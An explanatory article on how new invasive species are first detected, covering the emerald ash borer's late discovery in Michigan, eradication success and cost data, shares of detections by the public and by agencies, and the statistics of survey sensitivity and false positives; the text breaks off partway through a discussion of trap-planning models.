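# How New Invasive Species Are First Detected: Environmental DNA, Sentinel Sites, Traps and Public Reports, and What Early Detection in Deployed AI Would Need

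## What a first detection is and why its timing matters

An alien species is one that people have carried, on purpose or by accident, into a region it could not have reached on its own. Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, call such a species established once it reproduces regularly and sustains its own population, and invasive once it also spreads fast and far from where it came in. Several international bodies use "invasive" more narrowly, for alien species that do harm. Most introductions fail because the organisms die on the journey, land in the wrong climate or come in numbers too small to breed. Tobin (2018) notes in *Managing invasive species* that nobody can count these failures properly because they usually happen unseen. Border inspection cannot catch all the other species, since inspectors look at only about 2% of inbound cargo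 in the United States and about 10% in New Zealand.

An incursion is the arrival of a non-native species in an area where it was absent, before anyone knows whether it has established permanently. The first detection is the first confirmed record of the species there, and it may come years after the species arrived. This interval matters because the available responses change as an invasion proceeds. Tobin pairs each stage with what managers can do: risk analysis and inspection before arrival, detection and eradication while the species is establishing, quarantines and barrier zones once it is spreading, and after that only suppression and adaptation. A late first detection can therefore mean that eradication is no longer an option.

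### The emerald ash borer in Detroit

The emerald ash borer (*Agrilus planipennis*) is a metallic green beetle from eastern Asia, about half an inch long, whose larvae tunnel under the bark of ash trees and cut off the flow of nutrients to the crown. It probably reached Michigan in wooden packing material, and it spread unnoticed for years, largely because of its biology. According to Brockerhoff, Augustinus and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of attempts to eradicate Agrilus planipennis in North America*, symptoms first become noticeable about four years after an infestation begins. The earliest exit holes usually appear high in the canopy, where few people look, and by the time the tree is visibly ill, many adults have already flown away.

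*Fool Me Twice, Shame on Me*, by the historian Jordan Marché (2012), describes how people then saw signs of the beetle but mostly misread them. An arborist noticed sick ashes at a condominium complex west of Detroit in about 1998 and did not report them. State inspectors had seen the beetle's D-shaped exit holes in nursery ash trees several years before 2001, but blamed a native relative, the two-lined chestnut borer. In June 2001 arborists began telephoning David Roberts, a plant pathologist at Michigan State University. Roberts first suspected herbicide and then ash yellows, a bacterial disease. The genetic test for ash yellows worked best in early spring and would cost thousands of dollars that Roberts did not have. By August ashes were in severe decline across more than 36 square miles (93 km²).

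In September 2001 a property owner let an arborist cut into an infested trunk, and he found larvae under the bark. The university's insect diagnostician could identify their family and probably their genus, but not their species, because no key existed for such larvae. The diagnostician again suggested the chestnut borer. Roberts had doubts, because nobody had ever recorded that beetle on ash. The only way to settle it was to keep infested logs until adults came out, which took until late May 2002. A taxonomist in Michigan then could not match the adults to any North American species, an expert in Oregon needed males, and government entomologists in Washington found nothing like them in the Smithsonian's collection. Eduard Jendek in Bratislava, an authority on the group, confirmed the name on 9 July 2002, which is the date of the first detection.

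By then, inspectors had begun delimitation, the work of finding out how far an incursion has already spread. They surveyed at least 25 sites in each of 13 counties and by mid-July had found the borer in five of the counties. Entomologists thought the affected area probably exceeded a thousand square miles (2,600 km²). Canadian inspectors found beetles across the river in Windsor, Ontario, on 10 July, and on 16 July Michigan banned moving ash wood out of the five counties.

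Once officials have a boundary, they can try to kill every individual inside it (eradication), try to stop or slow the spread beyond it (containment), or accept the pest and protect what is worth protecting. Under Australia's formal procedure, a national committee uses the results of the delimiting survey to decide whether eradication is technically feasible and worth its cost (Carnegie and Nahrung, 2019, *Post-Border Forest Biosecurity in Australia*). A sound decision depends on an accurate boundary. After poplar rust, a fungal disease, was discovered in New South Wales in 1974, Australian authorities decided to eradicate it, but they gave up when they found it over a wider area.

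Brockerhoff and colleagues count 24 attempts by North American authorities to eradicate ash borer infestations found from 2002 onwards. The attempts took place in five US states and Ontario, and all of them failed. Eradication is no longer a goal for new infestations there, and cities now inject valuable trees with insecticide instead of felling everything nearby. TurfNet's *Invasive emerald ash borer continues its cross country trek* reports that by 2026 the beetle was present in 38 states and six Canadian provinces.

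### How investigators date an arrival afterwards

In July 2002 nobody knew how long the beetle had been in Michigan. One state official guessed at least five years. Siegert, McCullough and colleagues (2014) made a better estimate from tree rings in *Dendrochronological reconstruction of the epicentre and early spread of emerald ash borer*. A tree adds one ring a year, and the ring's width depends on the weather, so matching a dead tree's rings against those of living trees nearby shows the last year the dead tree grew. Mapping those years shows where the deaths began and how they spread. The earliest ash deaths dated from 1997. An infested ash takes about three to five years to die, the figure used in *Reconstruction of a biological invasion* (Siegert, McCullough and colleagues, 2009), so the beetle was in Michigan by the early to mid-1990s.

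The method gives only the latest possible date for arrival, because owners may have felled and burned the first trees to die, and a few founding beetles could have persisted for a while without killing any trees. Other estimates are earlier. Don't Move Firewood's *Emerald Ash Borer* says the beetle was established for at least ten years before its discovery, and cites work tracing the Detroit invasion and a separate one around Moscow to a probable common source in the late 1980s.

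Old specimens offer a second check. A larva collected on 7 September 2001, ten months before anyone could identify the species, is still in Michigan State University's insect collection under the label "at or near two-lined chestnut borer". *Emerald ash borer biology and invasion history* reports a longer gap in Russia, where the beetle turned up near Moscow in 2003 but was not officially identified until 2005. A third method, comparing the invaders' DNA with that of populations in the native range, can show where they came from and whether they arrived once or several times. It is less reliable for dating arrivals, because the estimates depend on assumed rates of mutation and population growth.

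The lag from the ash borer's arrival to its first detection was between seven and a little over ten years. At first there was little for a passer-by to see. Then, for about three years, at least one professional had seen sick trees and told nobody. Diagnosis took the last thirteen months. Marche holds that errors, indifference and slow responses made the losses worse, which seems right, but ashes were already dying in 1997. Even a perfect diagnosis on the day of the first telephone call in 2001 would have revealed an infestation covering dozens of square miles.

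### What a larger area does to cost and success

Tobin, Kean and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs*, compiled records of 672 programmes against insects and other arthropods in 91 countries between 1890 and 2010. Of the 505 with a known outcome, 395 had succeeded. Each tenfold increase in area cut the odds of success by a factor of 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5), a smaller effect than most accounts of eradication would lead readers to expect. At that rate, a programme with an 80% chance of success at 1 km² would still have about a 65% chance at 1,000 km².

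Costs, which the researchers had for 141 programmes, rose more steeply. Their fitted line gives about $0.6 million for an infestation of 1 km², $3.8 million for 100 km² and $10 million for 1,000 km², in 2005 dollars. Each tenfold increase in area multiplied the cost by about 2.6. Area accounted for roughly half of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), so the line predicts the cost of any single programme poorly.

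Success drops much more sharply in European records. *Eradication programs against non-native pests and pathogens of woody plants in Europe* (Branco, 2023) covers 848 official attempts since 1945. Success fell abruptly once an outbreak exceeded 100 hectares (1 km²) for arthropods or 10 hectares for pathogens. In almost a third of the cases, the organism had not yet left the plants or goods it came in with, and all of those attempts succeeded. Among organisms that had established, the success rate was 50% for arthropods and 61% for pathogens.

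Part of the disagreement may come from how Tobin and colleagues measured area. They used the quarantine zone or the treated zone, whichever was larger, and either can be far bigger than the area the pest occupies. Governments also seldom begin programmes that look hopeless, which flattens the slope. The researchers accept, too, that successes are almost certainly recorded more often than failures. On either set of figures, the ash borer was a bad prospect for eradication by 2002, when its range was more than two thousand times the European threshold for arthropods.

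Eradicating an invasive species costs more when it has spread over a larger area, as two infestations of the same moth in New Zealand show. Brockerhoff, Liebhold and colleagues (2010), in *Eradication of invasive forest insects*, report that the government eradicated the gum leaf skeletoniser, whose caterpillars strip eucalyptus leaves, from Mount Maunganui in 1997–98 for NZ$4 million. In 2003 the moth appeared in Auckland over a much larger area. Officials estimated that eradication would cost about NZ$120 million, against expected damage of NZ$101–142 million over twenty years, and did not attempt it.

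A larger infestation is harder to eradicate partly because there are more trees to treat, more landowners to persuade and a longer edge to patrol. Very small populations also often shrink on their own because individuals fail to find mates, which ecologists call an Allee effect, so a programme against a small patch may not have to kill every insect. In a large infestation, the survey can miss an outlying colony, which then keeps growing and starts others.

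The evidence that a faster response makes eradication more likely to succeed is mixed. In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) tested four supposed causes of success across 136 campaigns against invertebrates, weeds and plant diseases. Only the extent of the infestation had a clear effect. The time between arrival and the start of the campaign did not, though the researchers often had to count from the first record because nobody knew the arrival date. A later analysis of 173 campaigns, which Tobin and colleagues summarise, found that reaction time mattered. A quick response probably helps mainly by keeping the infested area small, and probably cannot make up for an infestation that was already large when it was found.

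A small area is not enough by itself. Howell, in *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, reviewed 111 government weed programmes and found four successes. All four covered less than a hectare in total, but so did many programmes that had not succeeded. Success also depends heavily on how easily people can find the species. In Tobin and colleagues' data, the odds of success were about eight times higher for conspicuous or easily trapped species than for cryptic ones, and wood borers did worst. However, most attempts to eradicate the Asian longhorned beetle, which is a wood borer, have worked because it is large and striking, members of the public often spot it, and it spreads slowly.

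### The terms and tools of surveillance

Active surveillance is planned searching, trapping or testing for new species, usually funded by a government or an industry. General surveillance, which many sources call passive surveillance, is detection by people who were not carrying out a planned search, such as a gardener, a grower or a researcher doing other work. General surveillance found the ash borer and accounts for a large share of first detections elsewhere.

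The reliability of a detection method depends on its sensitivity and its false positive rate. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the species is present. If a set of traps has a sensitivity of 30% for a population of a certain size, it will miss such a population seven times in ten, so empty traps are weak evidence of absence. The false positive rate is the probability of a positive result when the species is absent. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real finds, because nearly all surveillance takes place where the species is absent.

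The background detection rate is the chance per year that somebody notices and reports an incursion without any planned search. A surveillance programme has to beat this rate, since the only benefit of spending money on searches is finding an incursion sooner than chance would. For the ash borer, the rate must have been close to zero in the early years, and it rose only when whole streets of trees began to die.

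The tools fall into four groups. Environmental DNA (eDNA) is genetic material that organisms shed into water, soil or air, or onto surfaces, and a laboratory can use it to identify a species without anyone seeing the organism. Sentinels are plants, animals or sites that inspectors check regularly because a new pest is likely to appear there first. Traps and inspections around ports, airports and cargo depots concentrate the search where new species arrive. Public reporting schemes collect sightings from anyone with a phone or camera and pass the plausible ones to specialists.

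Whatever mix of methods they use, surveillance planners have to answer two questions. One is how small a population their plan would detect. New Zealand began trapping for gypsy moths in 1993 and ten years later caught a single male Hokkaido gypsy moth, a closely related species. The eradication that followed cost NZ$6 million, according to a 2010 review by Brockerhoff and colleagues. No trap for the ash borer is nearly as sensitive, because nobody has found a scent that attracts the beetle from a distance.

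The other question is what would be done on the day of a find: who identifies the specimen, who may enter private land, which treatments are ready, and who pays. Australia's experience with myrtle rust, a fungus that attacks eucalypts and their relatives, shows what can go wrong when this isn't settled in advance. Carnegie and Nahrung recount that after the fungus was discovered in 2010, officials decided too hastily that eradication was not feasible, amid confusion over its name. They later attempted eradication, but abandoned it within the year when the rust turned up in native forest.

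## Who has found new invaders

American agencies record what their traps catch and what border inspectors find, but for a long time nobody had a national record of who first noticed each new pest. Epanchin-Niell, Thompson and Treakle (2021) compiled one in *Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests*, covering plant pests first detected between 2010 and 2018. Whenever a new pest is found, the federal Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service convenes experts to write an assessment of where it could live, what it would attack and how far it has already spread. Epanchin-Niell said on the podcast Resources Radio (*It Takes a Village*) that many of these assessments contain a sentence or two about how the pest was discovered, and the team searched the assessments for those sentences.

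Popular Science's *A quarter of new invasive species were spotted by everyday citizen-scientists* describes data on 169 detections. Government agencies made 32% to 56% of them. Members of the public and farm and nursery operators, whom the researchers call independent sources, made 27% to 60%. Researchers and extension specialists (university staff who advise growers and gardeners) made 8% to 17%.

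The ranges are wide because a sentence or two often did not establish who found the pest first. In an assessment, news from Washington State could mean that a state inspector found the pest or answered a call from somebody who had seen it in the garden. The three lower figures add up to 67%, so the team apparently could not be sure which group came first for about a third of the pests. The share for independent sources is 27% if they get none of that third and 60% if they get all of it.

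Members of the public discovered at least 31% of the pests that experts expected to do serious economic or environmental damage, and they found a similar range of insects and diseases to the agencies. The researchers also compared their discovery dates with those on iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photographs of wildlife and other users help identify it. Epanchin-Niell told Popular Science that one pest appeared there three months before an agency recognised it.

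### Counts from Washington, Australia and New Zealand

Washington State's agriculture department recorded just over 50 new exotic pests in about 20 years. *Exotic pest detection in Washington State* (2011) attributes 20 of the records (36%) to residents who sent an unusual insect to a state or federal entomologist. Another 16 came from surveys for something else, and only about a third came from surveys aimed at a particular pest or crop, so nearly half of the official surveys' finds were incidental. According to Epanchin-Niell and colleagues, a later count by Looney and colleagues (2016), covering 24 years, also attributes 36% to independent sources.

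Carnegie and Nahrung counted 34 first detections of forest pests in Australia between 1996 and 2017, half of them insects and half pathogens. They placed each detection on a six-point scale of how deliberate the search was. From least to most deliberate, the categories are the public, industry, researchers working on something else, health surveys of plantations, inspections of high-risk sites (or searches during an emergency), and traps for one particular pest. The first three categories make up general surveillance and account for 71% of the detections. Researchers made 35%, the public 24% and industry 12%.

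Traps for a particular pest made no first detections. This is weak evidence against them, because Australia's main network of this kind is for the Asian gypsy moth, and by 2019 nobody had found that moth in the country by any method. A trap with a general-purpose lure caught one new species, a single male Chinese longhorn beetle, and searchers never found another. All the public's finds were on amenity trees, those in streets, parks and gardens. Nobody made a first detection in native forest.

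The highest figures for the public's share of detections come from New Zealand, where the law requires residents to report new pests. The public reported 63% of the new incursions investigated there in one year, and industry reported another 10%, according to an annual report from the Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI, 2018). Other researchers quote this figure, usually citing the report under its author's name, Bleach.

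The 63% is the public's share of the reports that investigators followed up, not of confirmed finds. In the year to June 2018, the ministry's plant health team received 1,260 reports, 936 of them from the public. Investigators dismissed 677 immediately because they saw no biological risk, and looked further into the other 583, of which the public had sent 367 (63%). Of the 583, 322 proved negative and 164 positive, and most of the rest were inconclusive or still open. A positive result meant a confirmed biological risk, which was not necessarily a species new to the country. Three cases led to a full biosecurity response, including one for great willowherb, an invasive weed that nobody had recorded in New Zealand before. The public probably sent slightly less than 63% of the 164 positive cases, since more than a third of the cases from biosecurity contractors and scientists were positive,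 compared with 28% of all cases investigated.

The ministry's count also leaves out what its own fruit fly traps, gypsy moth traps and site inspections found. *Site surveillance results are in* (2026), from the kiwifruit industry's biosecurity organisation, KVH, reports that inspections of high-risk sites found 32 organisms new to New Zealand in 2024/25. Older figures that Carnegie and Nahrung cite, for 2011 to 2014, include the official programmes. In those years the public found 42% of new plant pests, general surveillance as a whole (including the public) found 66%, and biosecurity officers found the remaining 34%.

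### Two conspicuous species

The public does best with species that are hard to overlook. Roe, Greenwood and Coyle (2024), in *Catching invasives with curiosity*, give the Asian longhorned beetle as an example. In 1996 a Brooklyn resident noticed odd damage on the maples in his neighbourhood, caught a beetle and handed it to the city's parks department, which is how the species was discovered in the United States. The researchers' *Timeline of detections of the Asian longhorned beetle* shows 12 further infestations in North America since then, and members of the public were the first to detect eight of them. Twelve infestations is a small sample, and few wood borers are as easy to notice.

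A much larger recent count covers the Asian tiger mosquito, which people notice because it bites them. It reached Spain in 2004. In *Integrating Citizen Science and Field Sampling into Next-Generation Early-Warning Systems*, Eritja, Sanpera-Calbet and colleagues (2025) determined whether field sampling or a phone app called Mosquito Alert had found it first in each municipality. People send photographs through the app, which software sorts and three specialists then check. Between 2014 and 2024, the app alone accounted for 24.6% of the 1,363 first detections. Adding the municipalities where both methods found the mosquito in the same year brings the figure to 31.8%.

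These records show spread within a country where the mosquito was already known to be present, so they are not quite comparable with the counts above. They do show how planned sampling can miss long-distance spread. Field teams tend to watch ports, transport hubs and municipalities next to infested ones. This works when the mosquito spreads over short distances, but freight can carry it much further, in unpredictable directions. Citizen reports also gave Spain its first record of another species, the Japanese bush mosquito, in Asturias in 2018. Nobody was surveying for it, because the nearest known population was more than a thousand kilometres away in north-eastern France.

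### Dates on citizen science platforms

González-Moreno, Anđelković and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen science platforms can effectively support early detection of invasive alien species*, compared the dates of official first records with those of citizen science sightings. They gathered 1,981 official first records from 40 European countries for 2010 to 2021, each covering one species in one country and reported by a government agency or a scientific publication. They then searched about 220 million observations from 22 citizen science datasets for the earliest sighting of the same species in the same country.

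They found a sighting for 687 of the pairs. The platform's first record came in an earlier year than the official one for 18% of these, in the same year for 31%, and in a later year for 50%. The researchers conclude that platforms are effective for early detection because they recorded half of the species no later than official sources did.

That conclusion is generous, partly because the comparison uses whole years, so a sighting eleven months after the official record can count as a tie. Some ties may be a single record entered twice, because officials sometimes take their first record from a platform. In others, naturalists may have gone looking after hearing of an official find. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities but could not separate them.

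A bigger problem is that the researchers left out 1,294 pairs because no platform had any record of the species in that country. If these count as misses, the platforms matched or beat the official date in about 17% of all pairs, and were ahead by at least a year in about 6%. These figures somewhat understate the platforms' performance, since some regional projects do not share their data with the international database the researchers searched. However, the search's time window favored the platforms. For a species with an official record in 2020, the search could find sightings from decades before but only about a year and a half after, so the comparison left out slow platform records of recent arrivals.

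Platforms were quicker to record vertebrates than plants or invertebrates, and two-thirds of the vertebrate records were birds, which have many dedicated watchers. Platforms also did relatively better, by about three years, when naturalists had already reported the species in a neighbouring country. The total amount of citizen recording in a country made no clear difference.

Regulation seemed to have the opposite effect. The European Union keeps a list of invasive species "of Union concern", which member states must survey for. For species on this list or under consideration for it, the official record came almost five years earlier, relative to the platform record, than for other species. Other official lists, such as the one for quarantine pests, had no detectable effect. González-Moreno and colleagues take the five-year difference as a sign that targeted surveillance works, but it rests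 on 21 of the 687 records. Belgium supplied 338 of the 687, and when the researchers left it out, only the type of organism and the sighting in a neighbouring country still had a significant effect. Listing may also speed up official reporting as much as detection, because governments have to notify the EU of these species whoever finds them.

### Who counts as the public

Carnegie and Nahrung report that general surveillance found 71% of 34 forest pests in Australia. Epanchin-Niell and colleagues cite the same study but give a figure of 36% for independent sources. The figures differ because Epanchin-Niell and colleagues count only finds by industry and the public, while Carnegie and Nahrung also count finds by researchers who came across a pest by accident, who were the largest group of finders.

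The table shows how much the choice affects each count. For the United States, the last column includes every find not made by the agencies.

| Count | Public only | With growers and industry | With researchers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| US plant pests, 2010–18 (Epanchin-Niell and colleagues) | not separated | 27–60% | 44–68% |
| Australian forest pests, 1996–2017 (Carnegie and Nahrung) | 24% | 36% | 71% |
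| New Zealand plant pests, 2011–14 (cited by Carnegie and Nahrung) | 42% | not separated | 66% |
| New Zealand reports investigated, 2017–18, without official programmes (MPI) | 63% | 73% | 78% |

Even with agreed categories, many finds would fit more than one. Washington State University's *Paper showcases Extension Entomology role in detecting new pests* describes the same research by Looney and colleagues that produced the 36% figure for independent sources. It reports that close to a quarter of the state's new insect pests were detected through the university's extension programmes, one of which trains volunteers called Master Gardeners. If one of these volunteers finds a beetle at home and takes it to the university, the find could reasonably be counted under either the public or extension.

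The detection of the emerald ash borer is also hard to classify. Arborists raised the alarm and a university plant pathologist pursued the diagnosis, so the credit could go to industry or to research.

The first column is the right one for deciding whether to advertise a hotline to householders. The last column is the right one for judging how much the official surveys miss, and it is also the least affected by disagreements over who counts as a grower or a gardener.

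### Why a large share can mislead

The public's high share of these finds doesn't show that public reports detect new species better than most other methods, because the figures cover only species that somebody found. Suppose 100 new species arrive in a country. Officials set traps for ten of them and catch nine, and the public notices 27 of the other 90. The public then has 75% of the finds, although its sensitivity was 30% and that of the traps was 90%. The count omits the 64 species that nobody noticed. If the government scrapped the traps and nobody else noticed the nine species they had caught, the public's share would rise to 100%, although the country would find nine fewer species.

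Something like this probably affects the real figures. When Carnegie and Nahrung wrote in 2019, Australia had no formal national programme for finding new forest pests after they had passed the border, so there were few official surveys to find a pest before general surveillance did. Official surveys have made a significantly larger share of the finds since 2010, as states began to inspect high-risk sites and plantation surveys started to look for exotic species. The public's share could therefore have fallen even if people were as observant as before.

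Geography has a similar effect within the United States. Peretti (2024), in *Researchers Identify Key Factors in the Spread of Insect Pests*, describes a study by Epanchin-Niell and others of more than 100 recent pest introductions across about 3,000 counties. The public was more likely to make the detection in populous counties, where more people can notice a pest. This was also true where farming contributes less to the local economy, probably because fewer growers, extension staff and agency surveyors work there.

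The counts are also a poor measure of promptness, because a find in the first month counts the same as one after several decades. The European house borer was found in the timber of a house in Perth in 2004, and it may have been in Western Australia for up to fifty years by then. Most of the plant pests that New Zealand detected between 1990 and 2003 had already spread too widely to be worth eradicating. Official surveys have also found invaders late. When Australian plantation surveys recently began testing for organisms that nobody had looked for properly, they found fungi and a nematode that had probably been in the country for years, if not decades.

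Epanchin-Niell and colleagues came closest to measuring how early each pest was found, by recording how widely it was thought to have spread when it was first detected. On that measure the public did about as well as the agencies. Epanchin-Niell cautioned on Resources Radio that agencies have the means to map a pest they have found, but when a member of the public finds one, there may be little information about where else it occurs. A pest found by the public can therefore seem less widespread than it is.

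Some evidence suggests that the public finds invaders early enough to be useful. Australia eradicated only one forest pest in the period, a pinewood nematode in Melbourne, and that effort began with a report from the public. Carnegie and Nahrung also cite an international analysis in which eradication succeeded more often after passive detection than after searches of high-risk sites. But the species that people happen to notice are also the easiest for eradication teams to find again, which may explain some of the higher success rate.

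### Species that were on nobody's list

The counts show that planned searches miss a great deal. Even on the reading most favourable to the agencies, 44% of new American plant pests were found some other way. The Australian and New Zealand figures also suggest this, and the conclusion holds whether or not nursery owners are counted as members of the public.

One reason is that planned searches usually start from a list of expected species, and most arrivals are not on it. Of the 34 Australian forest pests, 85% were species that government and industry had not flagged as significant risks before they arrived. Many of the 34 have done little harm, so leaving them off the list was often reasonable. But six of the eight that later caused moderate or serious damage had not been on a priority list.

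Better forecasting would have predicted only some of these. Giant pine scale, a sap-sucking insect, had never invaded outside its native region before it appeared in Melbourne and Adelaide in 2014. The Monterey pine aphid had done little damage in other places it invaded, but in Australia it became one of the four worst forest pests of the period. Sap-suckers and their relatives made up about a third of the new detections, but in 2019 Australia's list of high-priority forest pests included none.

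## Deciding how much to search and where

Nobody can search everywhere for every species, least of all for species that are on no list, so survey planners have to choose how many samples to take, where to take them and when to stop. The calculations are the same whether a sample is a trap, a jar of pond water, a sentinel tree or an inspector's walk through a timber yard, and they all start from p, the sensitivity of a single sample.

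### How sensitivity builds up over many samples

If each sample has probability p of detecting a species that is present, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the sensitivity of the whole survey is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.05, one sample has only a 5% chance of detecting the species, but 59 samples have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. Each additional sample adds less sensitivity than the one before. The first 14 samples bring it to 51% and 45 bring it to 90%, but reaching 99% takes 90 samples.

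p depends on how far the pest has spread as well as on how good the trap is. Suppose 100 traps are placed at random in a 100 km² site, and each has a 60% chance of catching a pest that occupies the ground around it. When the pest occupies 1 km², each trap has a 1% chance of being in the occupied area, so p is 0.6% and the network's sensitivity is 45%. When the pest occupies 10 km², p is 6% and the sensitivity is 99.8%. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the population size it was calculated for, which survey designers call the design prevalence.

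The sensitivities of different methods are combined in the same way, by multiplying each method's chance of missing the species. If traps have a sensitivity of 30%, site inspections 50% and public reports 40%, the chance that all three miss is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the combined sensitivity is 79%.

All this assumes that samples are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by the next more likely. Samples taken close together break that assumption. Suppose a pest occupies 5% of a district and a test never fails where the pest is present. Fifty-nine samples at random points would find it 95% of the time. If the team instead takes six samples within a few metres of each other at each of ten random points, all six will fall either inside the infested area or outside it. The 60 samples are then no more likely to find the pest than ten would be, and the sensitivity is 40%. A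 regular grid increases sensitivity, because at least one point must fall inside the infested patch if the gaps between points are small enough compared with the patch. Berec, Kean and colleagues (2014), in *Designing efficient surveys*, modelled arrangements from random to fixed grids because the spacing of traps can affect the cost of eradication as well as the chance of detection.

Samples can also fail together because they share a weakness. If there is a 20% chance that a newly arrived beetle ignores a certain lure, no number of traps with that lure can raise the sensitivity above 80%. DNA surveyors often use occupancy models to estimate p from repeated samples at the same sites, but those samples can share a weakness too.

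Even a large number of traps can have low sensitivity. The standard American quarantine grid for the Mexican fruit fly has 760 traps, packed most densely around the place where the outbreak began. Stutts, Caton and colleagues (2026) simulated this grid in *Evaluating the impacts of trap and lure costs and attractiveness* and found an average capture probability of only 23% over 30 days. The probability is low because the lure is weak. They assumed that a fly 5 metres from a trap has a 65% chance of being caught, and most flies never come that close.

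### What a negative survey shows

When a survey finds nothing, the chance that the species is present depends on both the survey's sensitivity and the prior probability, which is how likely the species was to be there before the survey. If 1,000 sites each have a 10% prior chance of having a pest, about 100 of them have it. Surveys with 80% sensitivity find it at 80 of those sites and miss it at 20. The other 900 sites also produce negative results, so 20 of the 920 negatives come from sites with the pest. The chance that the pest is absent after a negative survey is therefore about 97.8%, not 80%.

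By Bayes' rule, if the prior chance of presence is q, the survey's sensitivity is S and there are no false positives, the chance that the species is present despite a negative survey is q(1 − S) / [q(1 − S) + 1 − q]. If the prior had been 50%, perhaps because somebody had reported a plausible sighting, the same negative survey would have left a 17% chance of presence. *Invasive species eradication*, a paper on how managers decide that a campaign has succeeded, cautions for this reason that sensitivity alone is not a proper measure of success.

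A second negative survey reduces the probability of presence from 2.2% to 0.4%, if its misses are independent of the first survey's. The probability cannot keep falling towards zero, because new individuals may arrive between surveys. With a 1% chance of arrival each year and an annual survey of 80% sensitivity, repeated negative surveys leave the probability at about 0.25% just after each survey, and it rises to about 1.25% before the next.

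Skeptics may question the choice of prior, so it helps to repeat the calculation with several. *Using spatially explicit surveillance models to provide confidence* does this for a campaign against Argentine ants, after which repeated surveys found no ants. The median probability that the ants were gone was 95.7%, and the lowest result under other priors was 94.3%. One of the priors put the initial chance of success at only about 25%. Raising that to 95% requires surveys with a combined sensitivity of about 98%, so the conclusion that the ants were gone depended on a great deal of searching.

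The hardest case is a single capture or an unconfirmed sighting of an animal that hides well. Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, point out that finding a second individual would prove there is a population, but searchers can only estimate the probability that there isn't one. Searching is expensive and can't go on forever, but stopping too soon lets any existing population grow.

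An agency can stop surveying when the next survey would cost more than it is expected to save. Suppose a population missed now would cost $10 million more to deal with later. If there is a 2.2% chance that it is there, another survey with 80% sensitivity has a 1.7% chance of finding it, and is worth paying for if it costs less than about $170,000. If that survey finds nothing either, a third is worth only about $35,000. Agencies may prefer to stop after a fixed period without finds, such as the two years used in Auckland's hornet campaign, because that rule is easier to explain and defend.

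### What a positive result shows

False positives matter most when the species is rare. If each of 10,000 sites has a 1% chance of having the species before testing, then on average 100 sites have it and 9,900 don't. A test with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would then give 90 true positives and 99 false positives. Only 90 of the 189 positives are real, so a site that tests positive has a 48% chance of having the species.

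The chance that the species is present after a positive result changes sharply with the prior. It is 91% at a busy port with a prior of 10%, but only 8% at a remote lake with a prior of 0.1%. People who forget the prior, a mistake known as base-rate neglect, tend to treat all three positive results as near-certain because the test is "99% accurate" on clean sites.

Taking more samples makes this worse unless the rules for calling a survey positive change too. If each sample has a 1% false positive rate, the 59-sample survey for p = 0.05 would produce at least one false positive at 45% of clean sites. If the errors are independent, a second positive on a repeat test would raise the 48% to 99%. But if laboratory contamination caused the first positive, it may well cause the second.

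False positives are less of a problem with a trapped beetle, since one taxonomist can identify it and another can check. Most economic models of trapping therefore leave them out. Models of disease surveillance are more likely to include them. *Optimal sampling frequency and site selection for wastewater and environmental surveillance*, for example, includes a separate false-positive rate for each testing site in its formula for total cost.

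### Paying for search now or for a larger infestation later

Search costs money every year, whether or not anything has arrived. Less search means an incursion is larger when somebody finds it, and so costs more to deal with. The cheapest plan minimises the sum of the two costs.

*Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance* illustrates this with a pathogen that doubles at every time step and tests that never miss it. Each test and each unit of pathogen present at detection adds 1 to the total cost, and testing starts about 25 steps before the pathogen appears. Testing every two steps takes 13 tests and finds the pathogen at size 2, for a total of 15. Testing every three steps takes nine tests and finds it at size 4, for a total of 13. Testing every four steps takes seven tests and finds it at size 8, for a total of 15. These totals depend on when the pathogen emerges,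 so a real plan has to average over many possible arrival dates.

### Illustration: a pest that spreads in a circle

The benefit of paid search also depends on who else might notice the pest. Suppose a pest spreads in a circle whose radius grows by 1 km a year, so that after t years it occupies πt² km². Suppose too that somebody finds it at a constant rate h per year, regardless of the area it occupies. A rate of 0.2 corresponds to an 18% chance of detection in any one year. The average time to detection is then 1/h years, the average of the squared time is 2/h², and the expected area at detection is 2π/h² km².

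Rates from different sources can be added together. The table shows the effect of adding a government survey with a rate of 0.3 in two places, one where people seldom notice new pests and one where they usually do.

| Background rate | Expected area without survey | Expected area with survey | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 157 km² | 25 km² | 132 km² |
| 0.8 | 9.8 km² | 5.2 km² | 4.6 km² |

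For the same price, the same survey saves about 29 times as much area in the first of the two places as in the second, because paid searches add the most where nobody else would notice the species.

Individual incursions vary widely around these averages. At a rate of 0.2, half are detected within three and a half years, before they cover 38 km². About a quarter go undetected for more than seven years and grow beyond the average of 157 km². Much of the survey's benefit comes from preventing these late detections.

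The weakest assumption is that the detection rate is constant, since a large infestation is easier to find than a small one. If both the background rate and the survey rate grow in proportion to the infested area, doubling all detection effort cuts the expected area by 37%, compared with 75% when the rates are constant. With the two sources in the same proportions as in the table, the survey still saves more area where the background rate is low than where it is high, but about six times as much rather than 29 times.

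A government can also raise the background rate through public engagement. *Public Contributions to Early Detection of New Invasive Pests* cites an estimate that $1 million of public engagement about fire ants in Queensland achieved the same level of detection as $60 million of active surveillance would have. Fire ants are conspicuous and sting, so the ratio would probably be much lower for a wood borer.

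### What the published models recommend

The best-known model of this kind estimates how many baited traps New Zealand should run over 30 years at four ports (Auckland, Tauranga, Wellington and Christchurch) to detect arriving wood borers and bark beetles. Epanchin-Niell, Brockerhoff and colleagues presented it in *Designing cost-efficient surveillance strategies for early detection of invasive species* (2013). The journal version, *Designing cost-efficient surveillance for early detection and control of multiple biological invaders*, followed in 2014.

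In the model, each new population grows as an expanding circle. Each year the traps may detect it, and detection is more likely with more traps or a larger circle. After detection, managers try to eradicate the population only if the expected saving exceeds the cost, and the attempt may fail. The researchers estimated the cost of eradication from 25 past programmes against wood-boring insects and the chance of success from 34, of which 13 had succeeded. They assumed that a trap inside an infested area detects the pest 60% of the time, and that traps in the riskiest fifth of each city would cover 80% of arrivals there.

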